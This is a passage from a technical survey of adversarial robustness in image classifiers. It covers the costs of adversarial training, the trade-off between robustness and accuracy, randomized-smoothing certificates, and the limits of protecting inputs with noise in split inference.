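| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leaderboard's best, July 2026 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
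| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Even the best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a quarter of the test pictures under attack, although ordinary networks classify almost all of them correctly without an attack.

### Costs in computation, accuracy and data

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation in each training step by nine. Wang and colleagues saved computation by training mostly on shrunken pictures with one or two attack steps, then briefly on larger pictures with three. They trained their biggest network, which has a billion weights, on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. Training it still took about 15 times as much computation as training the previous record holder, and without the shortcuts it would have taken about 20 times as much as it did.

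Robust networks also make more mistakes on clean pictures. Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of the same design and found that, on average, they were less accurate by 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks had used extra training data, so the accuracy lost to robustness may be greater than the comparison shows. Scale can recover some of the lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy of 83.9 per cent, which is above the median of 82.6 per cent for the ordinary ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison, though well below the best, at 91.0 per cent.

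More training data greatly improves robustness. The 2020 leaderboard lists two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The one trained with extra images had a robust accuracy of 65.9 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent for the one trained without them. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that robustness can require on the order of √d times as many examples as accuracy, which helps to explain the difference.

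Suppose two classes of pictures have averages μ and −μ. Each of the 3,072 entries of μ is +1 or −1, and each pixel value varies around its average with a standard deviation of 3.7. A linear classifier that uses a single example from the first class as its weights is right about 99.99 per cent of the time on clean pictures, but only about 2 per cent against an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5. Most of each weight is noise, which largely cancels out on clean pictures, but the attacker can exploit it in every entry. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise to a fifth, and the classifier then makes almost no mistakes with or without the attack.

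### Attacks outside the training budget

The protection is also limited to perturbations similar to those in training. A digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just above that size. Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network only against L∞ attacks and tested it in other norms. Its robust accuracy was 70.4 per cent at an L2 budget of 2, but only 46.7 per cent at an L1 budget of 75. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so this budget would let an attacker turn 25 black pixels white. An earlier network of the same kind scored only 23.9 per cent on the L1 test. Larger scale therefore improved protection against unfamiliar attacks too, although the protection still varied between norms.

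### A case where robustness and accuracy conflict

Part of the loss in clean accuracy may be unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The class y is +1 or −1. The first input equals y with a probability of, say, 95 per cent and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

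For d = 3,072 and η = 0.05, a classifier that adds up the weak inputs is right 99.7 per cent of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can subtract 0.1y from each weak input, which moves their means to −0.05y and reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.3 per cent. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.1 cannot turn +1 into −1.

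Combining the inputs in a cleverer way doesn't help. After the attack, an example of class +1 usually has a first input of +1 and weak inputs with a mean of −0.05. In clean data, the only examples like this are the rare ones of class −1 whose first input has the wrong sign. A very accurate classifier must label these −1, so it will also label the attacked examples −1, and those are 19 times as common. Robust accuracy can therefore be at most 19 times the error rate on clean data. At a clean accuracy of 99 per cent, it can't exceed 19 per cent.

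The conflict between accuracy and robustness arises because an attacker can make one class look exactly like the other. If any two possible pictures from different classes differed by more than 2ε in at least one pixel value, labelling every picture by the nearest class would be perfectly accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes are about 0.21 apart in L∞ distance, more than three times the 0.063 required when ε is 8/255. They attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods rather than the data.

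Distances between sampled pictures are weak evidence that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, any two from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some input. That is 30 times the attacker's budget, yet robustness and accuracy still conflict. A better test is whether people can still recognise the original class after an attack.

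### Scaling and pictures that lose their class

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out such a test after asking how far scale could take adversarial training. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent even with unlimited computation and perfect artificial pictures. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024.

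The formula also suggested that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, was about one percentage point more robust.

To find out why accuracy might level off, three members of the team and the model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the right label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures no longer showed their original class. Some had become unclear, but in 39 per cent of the 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding these 727 pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent.

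Assuming people would have recognised every picture that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5 per cent. This is close to the predicted limit, but the match may be a coincidence. The human figure depends on attacks against one network, and a more robust network might force attackers to make more visible changes. The sample was also very small, consisting of three people from the research team.

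The study suggests that part of the conflict is real at a budget of 8/255, because an attack can make about 7 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures lose their class. But this does not account for most of the network's mistakes, since the other 1,902 pictures still passed as valid. It is also unclear whether ImageNet has a similar limit. When Wang and colleagues increased network size, training data and training length together, clean and robust accuracy both rose and had not levelled off at the largest scale. Their pictures were larger than CIFAR-10's, and their L∞ budget was half the size.

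### Gradients that people can recognise

Adversarial training also changes what the input gradient looks like. In the earlier example with a strong measurement and a faint but reliable one, the most accurate classifier relies mainly on the faint measurement. An attack with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can reverse that measurement, cutting the classifier's accuracy from 98.7 to about 8 per cent. The most robust classifier therefore gives the faint measurement a weight of zero, and its accuracy is 84 per cent on clean data and 79 per cent under attack.

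The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its weights. Before robust training, this gradient points almost entirely along the faint measurement, and afterwards only along the strong one. The argument is exact only for linear classifiers, but deep networks change similarly. Tsipras and colleagues found that the input gradients of ordinary networks look like static, while those of robust networks follow the edges and shapes of the object. Large perturbations computed against a robust network can make a picture visibly resemble another class.

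Such perturbations also affect people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv and colleagues (2023), in which adversarial images misled people more easily when the attacked network was robust. But among the 17 robust networks mentioned earlier, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a network's robust accuracy and its agreement with people. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only near the training pictures, and the pictures Reznik and colleagues generated did not have to be near them.

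Recognisable gradients may make model inversion easier. This attack adjusts an image until a face recogniser confidently assigns it to a particular person. The image is more likely to show the person's face if the recogniser relies on visible features, because faint patterns can produce a confident match without a good likeness. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained a face recogniser to favour non-robust features, and the share of reconstructions that a separate network matched to the right person fell from 84 to 6.5 per cent.

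## Random noise as a defence and what it can guarantee

Random noise takes far less computation to generate than the attacks used in adversarial training, so researchers have also tried it as a defence. They add it to the training pictures, to the pictures given to a trained network, or to the activations inside the network.

### Training on noisy pictures

Gaussian augmentation adds fresh Gaussian noise to every training picture and keeps the original label. The network learns to recognise objects through the noise, so it makes fewer mistakes on randomly perturbed pictures.

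Training with random noise protects a network much less against chosen perturbations than against random ones. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves the picture by only 0.1 along any single direction, including the one an attacker would choose, so the training pictures rarely include a larger change in that direction.

Under the flat-boundary formula of Ford and colleagues, the distance to the nearest mistake grows slowly as the error rate in noise falls. If training cuts the error rate at σ = 0.1 from 10 to 1 per cent, that distance grows from 0.13 to 0.23, so an attacker needs a perturbation less than twice as long.

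### Noise added to a finished network

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared defences that perturb each picture before an ordinary network classifies it. Some added random noise, while others compressed the picture or reduced its number of colours. The attacks had lowered the undefended networks' accuracy to zero, and perturbing the attacked pictures raised it to about 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 70 per cent on ImageNet. Accuracy depended on the size of the perturbation but little on its type.

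These defences work because an attack designed to find the smallest perturbation stops just past the boundary, where a random push often restores the right answer. An attacker who expects the noise can move the picture further past the boundary, and doesn't need to know which defence is in use. When Dziedzic and Krishnan computed attacks against Laplace noise and tested them on a network defended with Gaussian noise, the network's accuracy was 23.8 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent on clean pictures. With more computation, such attacks reduced accuracy to zero.

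The networks tested showed almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the perturbations were also applied during training. In one experiment, noise was added to the weights. At σ = 0.01 the noise neither harmed accuracy nor improved robustness, and at 0.02 it reduced accuracy to chance. A network trained with such noise tolerated σ = 0.07 and became more robust, although it lost some accuracy on clean images.

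Adding noise before every convolutional layer, both in training and in use, worked better. The resulting network did better than one trained on adversarial examples under the Carlini and Wagner attack, but worse under PGD. Accuracy fell by about another 10 per cent when the attacker averaged the gradient over ten random draws of the noise, so some of the network's apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

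*May the Noise be with you* (2023) describes a network that was trained with Gaussian noise in its first layer and without adversarial examples, yet was about as robust as adversarially trained networks. A stronger attack could still lower the measured robustness, as with any defence tested only by attacks.

### Pixels as records in a database

Noise can also give a guarantee against every attack within a stated size. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) derives one by treating a picture as a database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds enough noise to make the network's scores differentially private with respect to small changes in the picture. The final answer is the class with the highest average score over many draws of the noise.

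Let A(x) be the noisy score of one class, a number between 0 and 1. Its average equals the probability that A(x) exceeds a threshold t, integrated over all t from 0 to 1. Differential privacy limits each of these probabilities:

P[A(x) > t] ≤ e^(ε_DP) · P[A(x + δ) > t] + δ_DP

Integrating both sides gives the same limit for the averages:

average of A(x) ≤ e^(ε_DP) · average of A(x + δ) + δ_DP

The inequality also holds with x and x + δ exchanged. An attack can therefore lower the average score of the true class no further than (its old average − δ_DP) / e^(ε_DP), and raise that of any other class no further than e^(ε_DP) · (its old average) + δ_DP. If the lower bound for the true class is still larger than the upper bound for every other class, the attack cannot change the answer.

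Suppose "cat" has an average score of 0.9 and the next class 0.1, with noise of σ = 0.5 on every pixel value. The formula for the Gaussian mechanism then gives ε_DP = 0.9 and δ_DP = 0.08 for all perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.19. After any such attack, "cat" still scores at least (0.9 − 0.08) / e^0.9 = 0.333, and every other class scores at most e^0.9 × 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.326. A δ_DP of 0.08 would be far too large to protect anyone's data, but it does not invalidate the comparison here because both bounds already include it.

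The designer can add noise after the first layer instead of to the pixels and leave the rest of the network as it is, because later computation cannot weaken differential privacy. The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity of the layers before it. Lecuyer and colleagues hold this sensitivity fixed, because training would otherwise enlarge the weights in those layers until the noise hardly mattered. They advise adding the noise early, because their estimates of sensitivity become less precise over several layers.

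The defence certified 60 per cent of test pictures on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against changes of up to 0.1 in L2 norm. The networks lost 9.2 percentage points of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 8.5 on clean ImageNet pictures.

### The majority vote and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a much stronger guarantee without differential privacy. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that answers with the class the original gives most often to noisy copies of the picture. Let p_A be the share of copies that receive the most common class and p_B the share that receive the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 norm below

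R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the majority answer. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With the same noise and the same shares, the PixelDP calculation certifies only about 0.2, even with the best choice of ε_DP and δ_DP.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, where p_B = 1 − p_A. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof assumes only that the points the network labels "cat" make up a share p_A of the original cloud. The next step is to find the arrangement of "cat" points whose share of the cloud falls the most after the shift.

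For each point, compare its probability density after the shift with its density before. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on the point's position along δ, and it is lowest at the points furthest back. In the worst case, the "cat" points therefore fill everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in front of the picture. After the shift, the share of copies labelled "cat" is

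Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R.

Ford and colleagues' formula gives the same distance, with μ = 1 − p_A. This distance is a guarantee for the majority vote, because a flat boundary is the worst case, but only an estimate for an ordinary network, where the formula relies on the boundary being flat. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

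### Keeping the network accurate under noise

The theorem holds for any network, but a network that fails on noisy pictures gets a wrong majority answer or a tiny radius. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 28, and ordinary training includes nothing similar. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for three earlier methods that use Laplace or uniform noise. Without noise in training, they certified only 10 to 13 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures at an L1 budget of 0.5, which is close to guessing. With noise in training, they certified 56 to 70 per cent. Cohen and colleagues also trained their networks on pictures with the same level of noise they used for the vote.

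Another approach removes the noise before classification. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues trained a denoiser and placed it in front of an existing classifier, which they left unchanged. The denoiser and classifier together count as one network, so the theorem still applies.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. A diffusion model takes many steps to generate a new picture, but classifiers did better when it removed all the noise in one step. Carlini and colleagues suspect that further steps only destroy information about the original picture.

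Under strong noise, a denoiser may produce a clear picture of the wrong thing. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, fine-tuned the classifier on denoised pictures but left out those that no longer seemed to show the original class. This raised the share of certifiable ImageNet pictures from 29.5 to 39.4 per cent at an L2 radius of 2.0.

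### How many noisy copies a certificate needs

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the certifying program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower limit for p_A, which has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too high. If 90,000 of these copies receive the winning class, the limit is about 0.897. This gives a certified radius of 0.63, compared with 0.64 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9.

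Certifying a large radius requires many copies, because even a unanimous vote cannot prove that p_A is 1. The largest radius the program can certify is 1.5σ when 100 copies all agree, 3.2σ when 10,000 do, and 3.8σ when 100,000 do.

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on one graphics processor to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph. At that rate, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs would take more than 1,500 hours, as *RRISE* (2026) points out. Methods that use diffusion models can be even slower. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) measured 52 minutes per photograph for one such method, with only 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph.

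A prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, though the program gave no answer for 12 per cent of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker could make this happen more often by altering photographs to push the vote towards a tie.

Newer methods reduce the computation needed for certificates. Laplace-bridged smoothing replaces most of the sampling with a calculation and is nearly ten times as fast. RRISE trains a second network to predict the result of the vote.

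### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Unlike robust accuracy measured by running attacks, it is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy under any attack within the given radius, barring a small chance of sampling error.

| Images | L2 radius | Lecuyer and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
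|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 22% | 61% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2% | 43% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | – | 22% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 16% | 49% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | – | 37% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | – | 19% | 29.5% |

Better proofs explain only part of the progress, because Carlini and colleagues also used much larger networks and extra training data. Their method is weaker at large radii. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, it certified 13.1 per cent of pictures, while the best earlier method, which trained directly on noisy pictures, certified 23.4 per cent.

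Lei and colleagues combined denoising and classification in a single network. On ImageNet, the network outperformed the method of Carlini and colleagues at every radius, by 5.3 per cent on average, using about 1/85 of the computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that diffusion-based smoothing still outperformed a newer, faster alternative on ImageNet.

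Designers can also certify a network without noise by limiting how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. These certificates have no sampling error and need only one run of the network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best ImageNet result of this kind. Its network has two billion weights and certifies 22.4 per cent of photographs at a radius of 1.0, less than half the figure for smoothing with a diffusion model.

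### More noise, more pixels

In the formula for R, more noise directly increases the radius, but it also lowers p_A because it makes pictures harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model, an ordinary classifier and 10,000 noisy copies per picture.

| Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 |
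|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros arise because the number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. At σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote among 10,000 copies certifies a radius of only 0.8 (3.2 × 0.25).

Sun and colleagues reduce the conflict by choosing σ separately for each picture. A second smoothed network chooses σ, with a certificate that a small perturbation cannot change the choice. After further training of the classifier, this method certified 45.3 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 6.7 per cent at 2.0, with an accuracy of 70.5 per cent without attack. Each certificate took about 60 per cent longer to compute.

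Past a certain point, more noise makes the certified radius smaller. Suppose all the pictures that a network labels "cat" lie within a ball of radius 10 in 3,072 dimensions. The noise has a length of about 55σ, so once σ exceeds 0.18, most noisy copies of a picture at the centre land outside the ball. In experiments with simple shapes in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the certified radius rose to a peak as noise increased and then fell, and the peak was lower in higher dimensions.

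Dimension matters even more for L∞ guarantees, because an L2 radius of R covers an L∞ budget of only R/√d in d dimensions. A radius of 0.64 covers changes of about 3 levels out of 255 to each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 picture, but only 0.4 levels in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

Changing the type of noise does not solve this problem. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that the largest certifiable L∞ budget shrinks as 1/√d for a broad class of noise distributions that are independent across pixel values. However, Cohen and colleagues point out that larger photographs can tolerate more noise. A 224 by 224 photograph has 16 times as many pixels as a 56 by 56 version. Averaging blocks of 16 pixels divides the noise by four, so the larger photograph stays about as recognisable with σ four times as large.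 R can then also grow fourfold, which cancels the fourfold increase in √d.

The resulting L∞ guarantees are still weak. Covering the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, the σ = 1.0 network tested by Sun and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 7.3 per cent. The best adversarially trained network reaches 75.3 per cent at the 8/255 budget, but without a guarantee.

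### A stable answer does not hide the picture

A certificate protects the answer from an attacker, but it does not keep the picture private from whoever runs the classifier, because they receive the clean picture and add the noise afterwards.

If the user added the noise instead and sent 100,000 noisy copies for the vote, the operator could average them. This would reduce noise of σ = 0.5 to 0.5 / √100,000 = 0.0016, less than half a step on the 0–255 pixel scale. A single noisy copy would hide more detail, but the classifier must still be able to recognise the class in it, and the denoisers that make smoothing accurate would also help the operator reconstruct the picture.

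Someone who sees only the answer "cat" cannot tell which of two pictures within the certified radius produced it. But a radius of 0.64 covers only very similar pictures, and hiding which CIFAR-10 picture a user sent would require a guarantee for pictures up to 55.4 apart. The answer also reveals the class, which may itself be private, such as a diagnosis from a medical scan.

PixelDP does not protect the people in the training data, because it does not limit how much the weights depend on any training record. It limits how much the scores depend on the pixels of the picture being classified. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that this use of differential privacy is completely different from protecting a training set.

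## Hiding an input by adding noise to what the network computes

A user who wants a remote server to classify a picture while revealing as little else as possible can add noise before anything leaves the device. One option is to add it to the pixels and send the noisy picture. In split inference, the device instead runs the first layers of the network and sends their activations with noise added, and the server computes the class from those. Adding noise to activations is popular because it fits into existing systems, but it inevitably reduces accuracy somewhat, as *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) notes.

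### Noise on the pixels

To hide the difference between two pictures at ε_DP = 0.5 and δ_DP = 0.00001, the Gaussian mechanism needs a σ of 9.69 times the L2 distance between them.

| Difference to hide, for CIFAR-10 | L2 distance | σ on pixel values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half a level in every pixel value, or 25 levels in a single one | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 46 levels in every pixel value | 10 | 97 |
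| Any difference at all | 55.4 | 537 |

Balle and Wang's exact condition lowers these figures by a little over a quarter, which is too little to matter in practice. Even the noise in the top row is severe. At σ = 1.0, the smoothed classifier of Sun and colleagues classified 48 per cent of pictures correctly by taking a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of each, and a server that receives only one copy has far less information.

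*Inference Privacy* (Tian and Tandon, 2024) lets the user choose a radius and adds only enough noise to hide differences up to that size. For ε_DP = 1 and a radius of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.48. At that level, an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier got 26.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with about 95 per cent under negligible noise. Fine-tuning it on noisy pictures raised this to 67.3 per cent. At a radius of 0.2, it got 10.2 per cent right before fine-tuning and 36.2 per cent after.

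This accuracy comes with a useful guarantee only for differences that nobody would notice. For two pictures 10 apart, a hundred times the radius of 0.1, the guaranteed ε_DP rises from 1 to 100, which is too weak to protect privacy.

A strong guarantee for every pair of pictures is out of reach for any method. Suppose the server answers "cat" for a cat picture with probability a. If ε_DP is 0.5 for all pairs, the server must also answer "cat" for a picture of a ship with probability at least a/e^0.5. The same goes for the other classes, and the probabilities for each picture add up to 1. With ten equally common classes, accuracy can therefore be at most

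e^(ε_DP) / (e^(ε_DP) + 9),

ignoring the tiny δ_DP. At ε_DP = 0.5 this is 15.5 per cent, and an accuracy of 90 per cent requires an ε_DP of at least 4.4. The ceiling applies to noise on pixels, noise on activations and every other encoding.

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) proved impossibility results of this kind for schemes that encode each picture before a network learns from it. They also broke InstaHide, a scheme of this type that aimed at a weaker form of privacy. Most later work on activations has also had a weaker goal, to stop the server from reconstructing the picture.

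### The argument from fragile networks

A feature vector looks like a better place for noise than the pixels, because the network has already discarded some detail that the task does not need. But the existence of adversarial examples suggests a problem:

- (a) Noise hides the difference between two inputs only if it is large compared with the distance between their feature vectors.
- (b) A tiny change to the input can move the feature vector a long way.
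- (c) The noise must stay weak enough for the final classifier to work.
- (d) Some nearly identical inputs therefore remain distinguishable.

To make (a) precise, suppose the server knows that the user sent one of two pictures, each equally likely, whose feature vectors differ by z. The device has added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry. The best strategy is to pick the picture whose feature vector is closer to the message. This fails only when the noise carries the message more than halfway towards the wrong vector. Only the part of the noise along z matters, so the server is right with probability

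Φ(‖z‖ / 2σ).

If the two vectors are 0.1σ apart, this is 52 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. It rises to 69 per cent at a distance of σ and 93 per cent at 3σ.

The other two premises can be checked together. The final classifier compares weighted sums of the activations, so the boundary between two classes is flat in the space of feature vectors. If a picture's feature vector lies at a distance m from that boundary, noise pushes it across with probability Φ(−m/σ). To keep this probability below 5 per cent, m must be at least 1.645σ. The feature vector of an adversarial example for the other class must lie on the far side of the boundary, so ‖z‖ is at least m, however small the change to the pixels. The server can then tell the picture from its adversarial version at least 79 per cent of the time. If the noise may change the answer in only 1 per cent of cases, this rises to at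 least 88 per cent.

The argument is therefore sound, but its conclusion applies only to a picture and a nearly identical copy, and the difference between those two is rarely private. How much the conclusion matters depends on what kind of protection the user wants.

### Where the most sensitive direction decides

Differential privacy must cover every pair of inputs within the chosen radius, so the noise must be scaled to the largest distance between their feature vectors. With ε_DP = 0.5 and δ_DP = 0.00001, even the exact condition requires σ to be about 7 times ‖z‖. By the calculation above, σ can be at most ‖z‖/1.645 if the answer is to stay the same 95 per cent of the time. So when a picture has an adversarial example within the radius, noise that preserves the answer is at least 11 times too weak for differential privacy.

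Tian and Tandon tried adding noise to a network's output. The amount of noise needed depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, and that of the ordinary ResNet-18 was too large. They instead used a network designed to have a constant of at most 1, so that a change to the picture could not grow as it passed through the layers. With negligible noise, this network classified only about 72 per cent of pictures correctly. For ε_DP = 1, adding noise to the output reduced this to 60.6 per cent at a radius of 0.1 and 43.9 per cent at 0.2, while adding noise to the pixels reduced it to 12.5 and 10.0 per cent. But to add noise to the output, the user's device must run the whole network, so the user no longer needs the server to classify the picture.

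Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2023), in *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release*, offer a privacy guarantee for existing networks. They measure how much the encoder's output can change near the given picture, rather than in the worst case over all possible pictures. They prove that the local Lipschitz constant over that neighbourhood is at least as large as the sensitivity they need to limit. This allows less noise for pictures where the encoder is stable, even if it is fragile elsewhere.

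Some methods define the radius in terms of activations instead of pixels. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions Split-and-Denoise, which adds calibrated noise to the vectors that represent words in a language model. In *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) object that distances between such vectors often have no clear meaning, so it is hard to say what the guarantee protects.

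### A limit on how well an attacker can reconstruct the picture

An attacker who wants to reconstruct a picture must estimate every pixel value from the noisy feature vector, rather than choose from a short list of candidates. *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds* (Chaudhuri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses an inequality from the early 1950s to bound how precise these estimates can be.

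Let T be the attacker's estimate of pixel value k. Assume that T is unbiased, meaning that its average over the noise equals the true value for every picture. If the user sends x + δ instead of x, the average of T must change by δ_k, the change to that pixel value. But T depends only on the noisy vector, whose distribution hardly changes if ‖z‖ is small compared with σ. The average of T can then change by δ_k only if T varies widely.

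Write p and q for the probability densities of the noisy vector when the user sends x and x + δ. Then

δ_k = average of (T − x_k) · (q/p − 1),

where the average is over the noisy vectors for x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the right-hand side is at most the variance of T times the average of (q/p − 1)². For Gaussian noise, that last average is exp(‖z‖²/σ²) − 1. This gives the Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bound:

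variance of T ≥ δ_k² / (exp(‖z‖²/σ²) − 1).

The bound weakens very quickly as the feature vectors move apart. In the table, one pixel value changes from 0 to 1, so δ_k = 1.

| Distance ‖z‖ between the feature vectors | Best guess between the two pictures | Lowest standard deviation of an unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 52% | 10 |
| σ | 69% | 0.76 |
| 2σ | 84% | 0.14 |
| 3σ | 93% | 0.011 |

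On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.76 makes an estimate worthless. An error of 0.011 is about 3 levels out of 255, which few people would notice.

The inequality holds for every δ, so the defender may search for the one that gives the strongest guarantee. The ideal δ changes the picture a lot and the feature vector very little. For very small changes, z is approximately Jδ, where the Jacobian J lists the slope of every activation with respect to every pixel value. The bound then becomes the older Cramér-Rao bound:

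variance of T ≥ σ² · δ_k² / ‖Jδ‖².

Summed over all pixel values, the strongest version of the bound is σ²/s², where s is the smallest factor by which J stretches any direction. The Cramér-Rao bound requires the slopes in J to exist, while the Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bound also works where a network's output has a kink.

### Results for four networks

Chaudhuri and colleagues computed the bound for MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and 128 ImageNet photographs. They shrank the ImageNet photographs to 91 by 91 pixels and used a ResNet-18 and Swin-T, a small transformer, on them. They chose noise levels meant to reduce accuracy only slightly.

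| Pictures and network | Pixel values | Activations sent | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 784 | 784 | 97.9% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 3,072 | 3,072 | 70% | 50% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24,843 | 25,088 | 57% | 54% |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 24,843 | 37,632 | 64% | 54% |

To find a good δ, the program starts with a small random change to the feature vector and solves for the change to the picture that would cause it. It then computes the exact effect of that picture change, rescales the result and repeats. Each round favours directions that barely change the feature vector. The program tried 25 random starts per picture and kept the strongest bound. The bound is still valid if the search is imprecise, though it may be weaker.

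On MNIST, the bound guaranteed noticeable errors in an attacker's reconstruction, but the attacker could remove them by rounding, because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. On CIFAR-10, the bound nearly ruled out a decent reconstruction, but the noise lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points.

The ImageNet bounds were too small to be useful. When Chaudhuri and colleagues added errors of the guaranteed size to the original photographs, they could not see the difference. The search had found no substantial change to a photograph whose effect on the feature vector would be hidden by the noise. Both networks send more activations than the photograph has pixel values, so they can keep all of its detail, and the noise was too weak to hide the detail they kept.

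### Fragile networks can still hide most of a picture

The bound on reconstruction depends on the directions in which the network reacts least, so these results do not follow directly from adversarial examples, which show where it reacts most.

Consider an encoder with two inputs between 0 and 1. It multiplies the first by 100 and the second by 0.01, then adds noise with σ = 0.1 to both products. The server can recover the first input with an error of 0.1/100 = 0.001. For the second, the error of an unbiased estimate is 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the server can infer almost nothing about it from the message. If the class depends on whether the first input exceeds 0.5, an attacker can change the classification with a tiny perturbation when that input is 0.501, even though the second input stays hidden.

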